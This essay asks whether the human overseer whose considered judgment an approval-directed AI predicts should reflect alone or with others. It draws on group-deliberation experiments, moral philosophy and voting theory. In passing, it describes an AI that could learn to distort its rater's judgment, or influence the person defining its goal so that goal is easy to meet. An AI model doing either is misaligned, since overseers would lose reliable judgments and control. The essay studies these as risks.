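# Should an AI's overseer reflect alone or with others? Solitary and collective deliberation in defining considered judgment

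## What an overseer's considered judgment is, and why company could change it

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of AI system that chooses each action by predicting how highly a particular person, called the overseer, would rate it after thinking it over. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them), described the design in 2014 as an alternative to giving an AI a goal and letting it work out how to achieve it. The overseer's considered judgment is the verdict he or she would reach after reflecting under stated conditions, and it can differ a good deal from a first reaction. It is an open question what those conditions should be, including whether the overseer should reflect alone or with other people. That choice could change what the AI does.

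### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the AI Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to consider each case himself, because Arthur predicts what he would conclude.

This limits how good Arthur's choices can be. If Hugh would never see the merits of a brilliant plan, however long he looked, the plan gets a low rating and Arthur drops it. Better reflection by Hugh therefore leads to better decisions by Arthur. If talking to other people improves Hugh's reflection, an Arthur that predicts what he would conclude alone makes worse decisions than it could, but if talking to them mostly makes him agreeable, he should reflect alone.

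The phrase "at length" roughly fixes a duration but doesn't specify whether Hugh reflects alone or with others. He could spend the time by himself with a folder of documents, on the telephone to a friend who knows the field, or chairing a committee. Christiano's later essay *Abstract approval-direction* presents the design more formally. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would think *a* a good action "upon reflection". Christiano grants that V has no formal definition until someone defines both "the operator" and "upon reflection". Arthur needs a reflection procedure, which is a statement of who takes part, what information they have and how they give the verdict.

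Reflection might end in the same place whatever the company if it lasted centuries, but the reflection used to train an AI system would be much shorter. Christiano prefers to build such a system by supervised learning, in which the system learns from worked examples, and the examples have to come from people who really did reflect. *Abstract approval-direction* envisages something like week-long interactions between humans and existing AI systems, and elsewhere Christiano has suggested a few hours at his own desk under normal conditions. Nobody can fully think through a hard moral question in a week or an afternoon, so the people Hugh happened to talk to would probably affect his answer.

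### The charity's money

Suppose Arthur manages a small charity's fund, which now pays for a clinic in the charity's home town that reliably treats 200 people a year. Arthur proposes moving the money to a programme abroad that would treat 1,000 people if it works, and puts the chance of that at 40 per cent. The move would help 400 people on average, but more likely than not it would help nobody. Hugh must rate the proposal from 0 to 100.

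The figures are invented, but the mixture of factual and value questions is typical. Hugh has to judge whether 40 per cent is a sensible estimate, which is a question of fact. He also has to decide whether a sure benefit is worth more than a chance of a larger one, and whether the charity owes anything to a town that has come to rely on it. Those are questions of value.

Hugh gives a number rather than a yes or no because Arthur can't be certain what he will say. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that Hugh, after looking into the matter, would find the move slightly better than the clinic, and a 5 per cent chance that he would discover the foreign partner to be a fraud. If Hugh gives 100 to the best option and 0 to everything else, the expected ratings are 95 for the move and 5 for the clinic, so Arthur sends the money abroad. If Hugh would instead give 65 to a sound move,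 63 to the clinic and 0 to a fraud, the expected ratings are about 62 for the move and 63 for the clinic, so the money stays. The ratings therefore have to show how much is at stake as well as which option is better. Some ways of involving other people preserve that information better than others.

### Four ways to produce the rating

In solitary reflection, Hugh thinks without contact with other people, though he may read what they have written. He reads Arthur's figures, the evaluation reports and perhaps a letter from the clinic's director, thinks for some hours, and writes down 40.

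A consulted overseer talks with others and then decides alone. Hugh spends the same afternoon with an aid economist and a nurse from the clinic. After they leave, he writes down a number, which may still be 40, and he doesn't have to show it to them.

With pooled verdicts, several people judge separately and a rule combines the results. Suppose Hugh and four trustees rate the proposal without conferring and give 20, 40, 55, 60 and 90. The median, or middle value, is 55, and the mean is 53. The choice of rule matters more than the small gap between them suggests. If the trustee who said 20 learns of the fraud and says 0 instead, the mean falls to 49 but the median stays at 55, so the median doesn't reflect that trustee's well-founded alarm.

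To reach a joint verdict, the same five people discuss the proposal and agree on one number. It might be 55 or 70, or it might be 20 if the trustee who knows about the fraud speaks up and the others believe her. The agreed number can't be calculated from the five private ratings.

People use the word "collective" for the consulted overseer, the pooled verdicts and the joint verdict alike, which obscures an old division between the study of discussion and the study of aggregation. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, observes that normative political theorists have treated discussion as essential to democratic decisions, while formal theorists have concentrated on how to aggregate individual opinions. Some procedures combine the two. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion, so people talk together but answer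 separately. Jachimowicz and Puppe, in *Deliberation in group decisions*, had groups deliberate about how to divide money and varied whether they decided by the median or by unanimity.

### Why findings about one arrangement may not hold for another

An experiment from Munich comes close to comparing three of the arrangements. In *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, Keshmirian (2021) recruited 73 people in 16 groups of four or five. Participants first read 16 moral dilemmas in private. In each, a character violated a moral norm, by action or inaction, to benefit a larger number of people. Keshmirian's opening illustration is a journalist who ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because the story would sink a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Participants rated the character's decision from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). The groups then discussed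 eight of the dilemmas for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating. Finally, participants rated all 16 again, alone.

The agreed ratings were more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept a broken norm for the greater good, than the private ratings from either round. The two private rounds did not differ from each other. The first private ratings, taken together, amount to a pooled verdict; the agreed rating is a joint verdict; the last private rating is roughly what a consulted overseer would say. So here the pooled and consulted verdicts coincided and the joint verdict stood apart. A researcher who had recorded only the joint ratings would have reported that discussion makes people more utilitarian, and one who had recorded only the private ratings would have reported that it does nothing. Keshmirian's reading is that members consented to a group answer without necessarily believing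 it. (The match with a consulted overseer is only rough because the Munich participants had just signed up to a joint answer, which a consulted overseer never has to do.)

A second experiment, run online with 70 people, gave a less clear result. Ratings averaged 3.87 in private, 4.11 jointly and 4.01 in private afterwards. The joint ratings differed reliably from the first private round but not from the last (p = 0.4), so these data cannot show whether people returned fully or only partly to their original opinions. The study later appeared in the journal *Cognition* as *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, by Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022).

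In another study, discussion did change what people chose in private. Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021), in *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions*, gave 322 people choices about how to divide resources among others. One option kept the shares close to equal, one made the total as large as possible, and one, called maximin, made the smallest share as large as possible. After a first round, participants either reflected alone on similar decisions or discussed them in pairs, and then everyone chose again individually. Those who had talked moved from equal shares towards maximin, and the change lasted at least five months. Those who had reflected alone showed no such shift. Taken at face value, this means a consulted Hugh and a solitary Hugh can give different answers to the same question, even after both have had time to think. The first Munich experiment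 alone would have suggested that consultation makes no lasting difference.

We also can't assume that company shifts judgments in a particular direction. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 99 Chinese young adults whether they would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. Alone, 45.5 per cent chose to pull it. When they had to reach agreement in groups of three acquaintances, 35.5 per cent did. This is the opposite of the Munich shift, although the direct comparison fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.073). The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to culture or any other single cause. The Munich participants judged somebody else's decision, while the Chinese participants said what they would do themselves, among people they knew, and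 some groups that refused to act mentioned the legal trouble that would follow.

Studies of sharing also disagree. *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences* reports that ten minutes of written group discussion made people more egalitarian, whereas the pairs in the experiment by Ueshima and colleagues made fewer egalitarian choices. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the experiment with pairs offered maximin as a separate option, and without that option a person who wants to help the poorest can look like an egalitarian. Still, to follow the instruction "ask what Hugh would think after talking it over", Arthur would need to know whom Hugh would talk with, in what format, and whether they would have to agree at the end.

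### When a verdict deserves authority

A difference between two verdicts doesn't show which one Arthur should follow. A verdict is authoritative if the AI should act on it rather than merely count it as evidence. Four tests bear on whether a verdict is authoritative: accuracy, ownership, resistance to irrelevant influences, and acceptability to the people affected.

Accuracy applies where there is a fact to get right, but it doesn't require the overseer to know that fact. *Abstract approval-direction* describes an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it given what the AI knows. Likewise, Hugh's rating is inaccurate if the reports in front of him and Arthur never supported a figure of 40 per cent, not merely because the programme abroad happens to fail. *The Ends of Deliberation* lists, among the claims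 made by advocates of discussion, that it brings outcomes closer to an independent standard of good choice. The participants' own confidence isn't evidence of this. Minson and Mueller asked 252 people to estimate nine quantities, on subjects such as geography and commerce, either alone or in pairs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, people with a partner were more confident and less willing to take outside advice. Hugh may come out of a meeting more confident and give a more extreme rating without any better evidence for it.

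There is no agreed fact about what the charity owes the town, so the rating has to be checked mostly by the other tests.

Ownership is about whether the verdict is still Hugh's. Arthur's job is to do what Hugh would approve of, and a number Hugh went along with to end a meeting is poor evidence of that. Discussion doesn't always weaken ownership, though. Ueshima and colleagues analysed about 7,500 utterances from their pairs and suggest that some people who mostly cared about the poorest had first chosen equal shares by rule of thumb. If that is right, the conversation moved them closer to their own values. The case is harder if Hugh agrees beforehand to be bound by the trustees' median, because he has then chosen the procedure even if the result is not his opinion. Whether that is enough depends on why his approval matters. If it matters simply because he has the right to decide, he can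 presumably delegate that right, but if Arthur is supposed to track what Hugh values, the trustees' median may not reflect it.

The test of irrelevant influences is, in principle, the easiest to run. The chairman can speak last instead of first, or the job titles can be taken off the name cards, to see whether the rating changes. If it does, something other than reasons has changed it. Reflecting alone protects Hugh only partly, because he can still be tired and Arthur may be the only one briefing him. *Abstract approval-direction* raises the worry that a system trained on human ratings would come to propose actions that distort the rater's judgment merely by being seen. A nurse who knows the clinic might catch a slanted summary that Hugh would miss. But according to social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine votes, pooling judgments can give results that are arbitrary or open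 to manipulation. *The Ends of Deliberation* reports the claim that discussion can reduce both problems.

It isn't always obvious which influences are irrelevant. Keshmirian attributes the Munich shift to stress, arguing that approving of a broken norm is unpleasant and that people in a group share the burden. If so, mood affected the joint verdict, but anxiety could equally have been distorting the private ones. The online experiment's support for this explanation is mixed. Anxiety did fall after the group stage, but it was lowest after the final private round, when the ratings were no higher than the joint ones. A follow-up preprint, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a computational model to separate the possible causes. Its results suggest that groups are more sensitive to consequences but care about moral norms as much as individuals do. That seems more like a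 different weighing of reasons than relief at shared blame, which would make the joint verdict easier to defend.

Acceptability concerns the people who live with the decision. List writes that normative political theorists widely accept the view that democratic decisions require reasoned discussion, on terms of equality and respect, among those involved in them or subject to them. The clinic's patients might accept losing their funding after a fair hearing but reject the same rating if one man reached it alone. But the people abroad who stand to gain can't easily attend the hearing. And if the patients would accept only a rating that keeps the clinic open, a procedure designed to win their acceptance lets them decide, regardless of what Hugh thinks or how good the odds are for the 1,000.

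## Philosophical arguments for a lone judge and for a group

Alignment writers who want an AI to follow someone's considered judgment usually say something about the setting in which that person reflects, but they seldom argue about whether the person should reflect alone or with others. Four of their proposals range from one man at his desk to all of humanity. Most of the arguments that could decide between these settings come from moral philosophy, where the dispute is much older.

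### Who is present in four alignment proposals

In 2014, Christiano gave Hugh only a few hours at his desk, under normal conditions, out of worry that very long reflection would change the person doing it. Somebody who thought for long enough might come to care less about the real world, or might decide that he was living in a simulation. A few hours of reflection are less likely to have such effects and are easier for Arthur to predict. These reasons have nothing to do with other people. The desk suggests solitude, but many people normally work near colleagues, and Christiano doesn't say whether Hugh may consult them.

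An earlier and much stranger proposal, Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), tried to specify an AI's goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for saying what is good by describing how to find out, rather than by listing good things. In Christiano's version, a hypothetical person with a computer does the finding out, and the AI's goal depends on what that person eventually reports. The person starts alone and can have company only by creating it with the computer. Christiano didn't think this was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling an AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. A commenter in the online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* worried that the AI might find a way to influence the hypothetical person, so that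 he defined a goal that was easy to achieve. If that person were alone, nobody else would be there who might notice the influence.

The third proposal, from Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), gives Hugh a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. He is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. (HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH".) Christiano calls this his best precise specification so far of a person's enlightened judgment. Its advantage is that Hugh can divide the work. One copy checks where the figure of 40 per cent came from, another goes through the clinic's records, a third thinks about what the charity owes the town, and Hugh puts the answers together. No copy has to think for longer than an afternoon. But the copies, like Hugh, have never nursed a patient at the clinic,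 and they will tend to make the same mistakes he does.

A commenter called cousin_it raised a different problem, which is that the definition may fit more than one set of answers. HCH is a fixed point, meaning an answer that the process returns unchanged when it takes that answer as its input, and some processes have many. Suppose Hugh alone would rate the move abroad at 40, but he asks the machine for its rating too and gives its answer, *x*, a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Since the machine answers as Hugh does, *x* has to satisfy

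*x* = (1 − *w*) × 40 + *w* × *x*.

For any *w* below 1 the only solution is 40, so Hugh gains only by breaking the question up, not by putting the whole of it to himself again. If *w* equals 1, Hugh copies the machine's answer and the equation becomes *x* = *x*, which 3 and 97 satisfy as well as 40. A committee of real people who all wait to hear what the others think is in much the same position.

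In the fourth proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wants the first very powerful AI to act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". He includes the last clause because people live among other people. If the AI worked out who you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell, it would describe somebody who will never exist and leave out the social forces that help to make people nicer. He doesn't want every social influence in the forecast, and gives the most appealing trash-talk television as one that people might prefer to exclude.

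Other people have two roles in this scheme. They influence how each person would mature, and their own wishes count towards the result, weighted by strength and clarity as well as by number. Yudkowsky says that a strong, settled preference in 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a mild, muddled one in 60 per cent. Someone could accept the first role and reject the second. For example, Hugh might judge better for having grown up in good company and still be the only person whose rating counts.

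### The case for one judge

Philosophers have often explained moral claims by what an improved judge would say, and they have usually imagined a single judge. Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952) knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them vividly, has no stake in the outcome, is free of passion, is consistent, and is otherwise an ordinary person. On Firth's account, to call an act right is to say that such an observer would approve of it. Colleagues couldn't help this observer, because they could tell him nothing he didn't know and he has no bias for them to correct. But this argument depends on the observer being perfect. Hugh has only a folder of material and an afternoon, so a colleague could supply some of what he lacks.

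Peter Railton's version, from the 1980s, ties the judge to a particular person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, imagining himself back in the real Lonnie's position, would want himself to drink clear fluids there, and according to Railton that is what is good for Lonnie. This adviser has authority because he is Lonnie with better information. A panel of doctors might give the same advice, but their agreement would only be evidence of what the informed Lonnie would want.

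Railton used the adviser in Lonnie's case to explain what is good for a single person. When he turned to moral rightness, he took up a social point of view, which counts the interests of everyone affected equally. Hugh is deciding whether people in one country or another get medical treatment, so the social part of Railton's theory applies to him more directly than the part that favours a lone adviser.

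A stronger defence of solitude concerns trust. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, examines a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, on which you should value what an idealized version of you would value, and those things are valuable for you because that version would value them. In *On the limits of idealized values* he describes an imaginary adviser he sometimes uses, a "ghost" of himself that can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and has unlimited patience. It can change one thing in history and watch what follows. It isn't much cleverer than he is and can't redesign its own mind. It is also alone, with no copies of itself and nobody to talk to. Carlsmith says this relative ordinariness makes him trust the ghost more, because he knows what he is dealing with and it is more recognisably him.

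Carlsmith then gives the ghost more freedom. It can copy itself, use any technology, bring in anyone who has lived or might live, create new kinds of creature, and set up a parliament or a whole civilization. If one ghost tries a risky experiment on its own mind, crowds of others can watch over it. After as much of this as they like, the ghosts report what they value. Carlsmith would defer to them readily at first. As they become stranger, he still wishes them well but is less and less sure that their values have anything to do with his.

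Carlsmith's ghost is alone and unenhanced, while the civilization is both social and enhanced. His loss of trust could come from either difference, so it doesn't establish a preference for solitude. Another of his examples suggests that enhancement is the main cause. "Galaxy Joe" is a version of him with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can't explain why in terms that the present Joe would understand. Carlsmith is inclined to choose a world of happy puppies instead. Galaxy Joe may have no company at all, so enhancement alone could be what makes him a stranger to the present Joe.

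Yudkowsky uses "distance" to measure how hard it would be to explain the improved verdict to the person as he is now. The person would readily accept a short-distance verdict once he heard the explanation. He would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and a long-distance one would baffle him. If Hugh spent an afternoon talking with an aid economist and a nurse, he would probably reach a verdict that he could have explained to himself that morning. So the fear of becoming unrecognisable is a reason against very long or very strange reflection, as Christiano also thought, but only a weak reason against ordinary conversation.

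Another risk of conversation is that the result depends on whom Hugh happens to meet. Carlsmith imagines somebody who falls in with Suzy, a medical trainee who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency. He follows her to Delaware, reads Seneca, makes libertarian friends and ends up with values he would never have acquired otherwise. Books can change a solitary reader in the same way. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists, and asks whether an altruist's ideal reflection should include reading it. The altruist may think of the book as brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he will think it opened his eyes.

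Carlsmith, in discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman, considers testing whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If a charming trustee could have talked Hugh into either option, Hugh's agreement with him counts for very little. But the test rules out too much. People become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few regard the attachment as a mistake. Hugh's feeling for the clinic may be of this kind. Had he grown up near the programme abroad, he would probably feel the same loyalty to it, and a procedure that removed every such influence might remove something he wants Arthur to respect.

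### The case for company

Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice*, is perhaps the most widely used account of moral reflection. You begin with judgments you feel fairly sure about, look for principles that would explain them, and adjust both until they fit. Hugh might feel sure that the charity shouldn't close a clinic overnight, but also accept the principle that it should help as many people as it can. He then has to revise one of the two or find another principle, such as that people who have come to rely on a service are entitled to notice.

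Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the method, described it as one person bringing their considered judgments, principles and relevant background theories into line with each other. Critics complained that this is circular. If Hugh starts with a prejudice in favour of his own town, he may end with the same prejudice and a set of principles that support it. Daniels replied that the background theories give Hugh reasons, independent of his initial judgments, for choosing a principle.

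Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that Rawls himself had a social method in mind. Rawls describes justification as argument addressed to people who disagree with us, starting from something both sides accept. A proof from premises the other side rejects doesn't justify anything to them. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls coins the word "omnilogue" for a discussion that includes everyone. On Cunningham's reading, this partly answers the charge of circularity, because the judgments that go into the process come from many people and no single bias controls them. It also lets people share the work of reflection. Rawls wanted the reflecting person to consider every plausible conception of justice and all the relevant arguments, but doubted that anyone could.

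How much this supports a group depends on what the other people contribute. Cunningham grants that one exceptional person might manage the whole process alone, so he relies on other people to make up for limited minds and limited knowledge, which a good library also helps to do. Rawls's account of justification also covers arguing with ourselves when we are of two minds, which needs no second person. Cunningham considers the objection that Rawls's "we" is only the scholar's way of saying "I", and admits that the texts are ambiguous in places. He bases his case on the passages where Rawls speaks most clearly of agreement within a deliberating public.

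Jürgen Habermas gave a reason why reading can't replace deliberating with other people. His discourse principle holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. In his writings on moral argument, he insists that people must actually hold this discussion. Someone who works through the argument alone may misdescribe other people's interests, however fair he tries to be, and those people are best placed to correct him. Hugh may believe that the clinic's patients mainly want treatment and would be content to get it in the next town, but a patient who can't drive would tell him otherwise. Habermas made a related criticism of Rawls, whose hypothetical contract each citizen can work out alone.

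If Habermas is right, replacing one overseer with five wouldn't solve Arthur's problem. Arthur would still only be predicting what people would say to one another, and Habermas thinks the result is binding only if they actually have the discussion, however accurate the prediction. A defender of approval-direction can reply that Arthur needs a good estimate of the right answer, and that a prediction is enough if discussion matters because it uncovers mistakes. The reply fails if discussion matters because people are entitled to take part in it. Habermas's argument relies on both reasons, and they require different things from an AI.

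Rawls and Habermas were also concerned with general principles and norms. As Cunningham stresses, Rawls never meant reflective equilibrium as a procedure for particular decisions. It could help to settle whether a charity may withdraw a service from people who depend on it, and on what terms, but it wasn't designed to produce a rating of 40 for one transfer of money. Someone convinced by these arguments could therefore have a group work out the principles and let Hugh use them to rate each proposal.

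### Disagreement as evidence

Another argument for deliberating with others is that their opinions are evidence. Epistemologists call two people peers on a question if they have the same information about it and are equally good at judging it. Suppose Hugh reads the evaluation reports and gives the programme abroad a 40 per cent chance of success, while the aid economist, whom he regards as his peer, reads the same reports and gives it 10 per cent. On Adam Elga's equal-weight view, Hugh should not favour his own figure just because it is his. Before hearing the economist's answer, he would have said that if they disagreed, each was equally likely to have made the mistake, and the answer itself gives him no reason to change his mind.

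On the simplest version, Hugh takes the average, 25 per cent. The programme would then be expected to help 250 people, still more than the clinic's 200. If three peers say 10 per cent, the average of the four figures is 17.5 per cent, and the programme would be expected to help 175 people, fewer than the clinic. Whether three matching opinions deserve three times the weight of one depends on whether the peers reached them independently.

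Thomas Kelly objected that this leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the reports do support 40 per cent, and the economist has misread a table. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 25, although only Hugh read the reports correctly. Kelly holds that what each should believe depends on the reports as well as on the two opinions, and that Hugh may be entitled to stay closer to 40. In practice, though, Hugh can't tell by looking inward which of them misread the table, because the situation would feel the same to him whoever had made the mistake.

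Hugh and the economist could check the report together, and neither view of disagreement captures the value of doing so. Elga and Kelly ask what Hugh should believe once he knows the economist's figure, which he could learn from a note. Solitary reflection can use this evidence, provided somebody gives him the note. Conversation would also let him find out why the figures differ.

The argument also gets weaker as the question moves from fact to value. Elga himself noticed this, and describes two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many related questions, so each already thinks the other is wrong about most of what bears on abortion, and neither regards the other as a peer. A trustee who thinks a charity must never abandon its own town probably differs from Hugh about loyalty, risk and the purpose of charity. Hugh would therefore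 consider her a poor guide, and the equal-weight view wouldn't require him to change his mind. This is convenient for Hugh, because it excuses him from listening to the people whose views differ most from his.

The argument is even weaker under idealizing subjectivism. If the right answer for Hugh is whatever he would conclude under the proper conditions, the trustee's opinion is evidence of her values, and of his only if she resembles him or knows him well. A sister's warning that he will regret a choice may be better evidence than the opinion of a stranger with a doctorate in ethics.

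### Starting with a group in case the rules are wrong

Yudkowsky's main argument for starting with a collective is that it can correct the programmers' mistakes. The alternative is for the AI to give each individual what they would want, without combining anyone's wishes. He thinks this might be a good final arrangement but is a bad initial one, because somebody has to write the rules for how individuals may affect one another and for who counts as an individual. Separate individual wishes provide no way to revise those rules, so any error in them would be permanent. A collective could later decide to give everyone a private sphere, but people sealed in private spheres couldn't vote to restore the collective. He gives the example of an AI that followed only a baby's own wishes. It might turn the baby into something quite unlike a human adult, because a six-month-old's mind doesn't contain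 the wish to become one.

Yudkowsky admits that the collective is dangerous too. If 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after improvement, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. One questioner tells him that the possibility of such coercion doesn't sound right. He shares some of the worry but won't write a list of rights into the starting rules, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone, and he expects at least three of any ten rights he wrote would be wrong. As a safeguard he offers a "Last Judge", who might look at the predicted outcome and could say only yes or no, so the most inclusive of the four proposals may end with one person holding a veto.

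For a single overseer with limited powers, the argument about mistakes seems to favor starting with one judge instead, because one judge can bring in a group more easily than a group can hand the decision back to one person. Hugh can decide tomorrow to bring in the trustees, and Christiano's design lets Arthur change its overseer if the current overseer approves. Five trustees who must reach a joint verdict can return the decision to Hugh only if they all agree. Yudkowsky's worry applies again if millions of people each have their own Arthur, since no single overseer could then change the rules by which the Arthurs deal with one another.

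### Imagining the others

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, proposed a middle position in a 2000 article called *Democratic Deliberation Within*. He started from the problem that a large society can't fit everyone into one conversation. He also pointed out that much of the work of any conversation goes on inside the listeners, who have to reconstruct what the speaker means and set it against what they already think. People can do some of that work without the speaker. By imagining themselves in the position of others, with help from novels, films and other accounts of how those others live, they can make absent people present in their own minds. Goodin meant this to supplement public discussion, and didn't propose to abolish it. (He and Simon Niemeyer later looked for the effect in the records of a citizens' jury.)

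For Hugh this would mean reading the letter from the clinic's director and then imagining himself as one of the patients, getting up early, finding the clinic closed and working out who could drive him to the next town. He could do the same for a patient abroad who has no clinic at all. A real hearing tends to favour people who live nearby and speak well, and Hugh can at least try to correct for that when he imagines other people's situations. Arthur also has just one person to predict, since only Hugh is deliberating.

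But an imagined patient knows only what Hugh knows. She can remind him of a consideration he has neglected, but she can't tell him that the bus service stopped last year or that the foreign partner is a fraud. She also stops talking when he stops imagining her, whereas a real patient might keep talking until he answered. The copies of Hugh in HCH have the same limitation, so one told to speak for the patients would say only what Hugh thinks a patient would say. Imagination is therefore a better substitute for other people on questions of value than on questions of fact, because on questions of value Hugh may only need to take seriously something he already half knows.

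Carlsmith's ghost avoids this limit because it can observe other people's lives directly. Although it is alone, it knows more about those lives than any committee could tell it, and Carlsmith says they are vivid to the ghost but hazy to him. So his trust in the ghost supports judging alone only when the judge is extremely well informed about everybody else. He also says that, in his own life at least, thinking about ideal advisers mostly puts him in touch with what he already values, which is close to the use Goodin had in mind.

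### What a group's rules decide

Some writers who favour an ideal group imagine copies of one person arguing, betting, trading and voting. Others suggest a "moral parliament", whose delegates represent different moral views. Carlsmith asks how these bodies are supposed to run, since they need rules about who speaks, how votes count and what happens in a deadlock, and their advocates rarely specify them in detail. Calling for the best rules doesn't settle the matter, because people with different values will rank the rules differently. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

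The choice between the median and the mean can change the charity's decision. After one trustee discovered the fraud, the median rating was still 55 but the mean had fallen to 49. If the clinic is rated 52, the charity sends the money abroad under the median and keeps it at home under the mean. The trustees can't tell from the ratings alone which rule to use.

Solitude reduces the number of such choices but doesn't eliminate them. Somebody still has to decide how long Hugh thinks, what he reads first and whether he should be calm. Carlsmith asks why philosophers always want the ideal judge to reflect in a cool hour and not a hot one. Anger at the thought of a closed clinic might be an accurate response. When Hugh reflects alone, though, nobody has to choose a rule for combining opinions, which was the choice that changed where the money went.

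Carlsmith sees three difficulties with the obvious solution, which is to let Hugh choose the setting because Arthur seeks his approval. First, Hugh may be as torn about procedures as he is about the clinic. Second, his opinions about procedure would govern all his other opinions, and it isn't clear why they should. Third, he may be mistaken about procedure. If the procedure he favours turns out to discard something he cherishes, he might reasonably give it up instead. Asking an improved Hugh to choose doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to say how to improve him. Even if the improved Hugh endorses how he was improved, that doesn't help much, since a thoroughly brainwashed Hugh would endorse his brainwashing too.

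Carlsmith raises the same worry about the size of the process. If the right answer is what ten copies of you would say after a thousand years, with another ten checking every step, why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or more layers of checking? Every stopping point looks arbitrary, because a bigger process might have caught a mistake that the chosen one missed. He compares choosing a process to a contest to name the largest number.

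This objection is serious for somebody who wants the process to define what is valuable. Carlsmith says he isn't raising it against processes people might really run, or against somebody who only wants a process better than the available alternatives. Hugh only wants a better process. He has to decide whether to spend the afternoon alone or with the economist and the nurse, and he can do so without knowing what a thousand copies would say. Carlsmith also allows that people who can't agree on the best voting rule may all reject one that leaves everybody much worse off. The trustees could rule out letting the loudest member decide and go on arguing about medians and means.

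A commenter on Carlsmith's essay likes the idea of improving a judge in small steps, each approved by the judge, and thinks that we could often trust a slightly improved version of ourselves to choose the next step. This raises a harder problem for groups, because early steps can change who has power. Even a step that everyone approves can favour one side. Suppose the trustees all agree, sensibly, to take a month to read everything before they discuss the clinic. The retired trustee reads all of it, the one with two jobs reads only the summary, and from then on the retired trustee does most of the talking.

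The commenter thinks the same thing happens, and matters, inside one person, because people aren't single coherent agents. Hugh cares about both the total number of patients treated and keeping faith with the town. A morning with Arthur's spreadsheet strengthens the first concern, and a morning in the clinic's waiting room strengthens the second. Whichever comes first may influence how he spends the afternoon. If Hugh deliberates alone, no colleague can point out that he has done only one of the two. But he also has no colleague who stands to gain from the order in which he does things, as the retired trustee did, so it is less likely that somebody has arranged any shift in the balance.

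A second exchange in the comments concerns status. One commenter observes that human morality partly serves to signal good character and to coordinate groups, and asks whether an idealized self would keep signalling. Carlsmith answers that his ghost stands outside society and has little occasion to, although it starts with all his present values, including any desire for status. He expects that desire to fade as the ghost sees how small a part of the world Joe is, but he concedes that the ghost might seek admiration from imaginary peers. The commenter isn't persuaded, and asks why his own idealized self would turn out that way. Hugh is much less detached than the ghost. If he knows that the trustees will see his rating, he has an audience even when he is alone. If he talks to them first and then writes down a number they will never see, he has less reason to perform for them, though he may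 still write the number he would be proud to defend.

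## Formal models of independent and interacting judges

Mathematical models of voting, averaging and social learning show how much weight Hugh should give to agreement among his peers, and how discussion among them changes that weight. They apply most easily to the factual part of Hugh's problem. The programme would help 1,000 patients if it succeeded, and the clinic helps 200, so moving the money helps more people on average if the programme's chance of success is above 20 per cent. Hugh could ask a panel to vote on whether Arthur's reports support a chance above 20 per cent.

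### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions in modern form. A group chooses between two alternatives by majority vote, and one of them is correct whatever the group decides. Each member has the same probability *p*, above one half, of voting correctly. The members' votes are also independent, so whether one member is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

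If 11 trustees are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11 − *k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 11. Adding this up for *k* from 6 to 11 gives the chance that a majority is right, which is about 0.75, compared with 0.6 for a single trustee. With 101 trustees, the chance rises to about 0.98. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each trustee is right with probability 0.4, the chance that a majority of 11 is right falls to about 0.25.

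Suppose that on half of all questions the 11 trustees all go along with one member. On those questions the panel is only as accurate as one person, so its overall accuracy is halfway between 75 and 60 per cent, or about 68 per cent. Five independent trustees would do as well. Adding more people can't raise this panel's accuracy above 80 per cent, because it would still be only as accurate as one person on half the questions.

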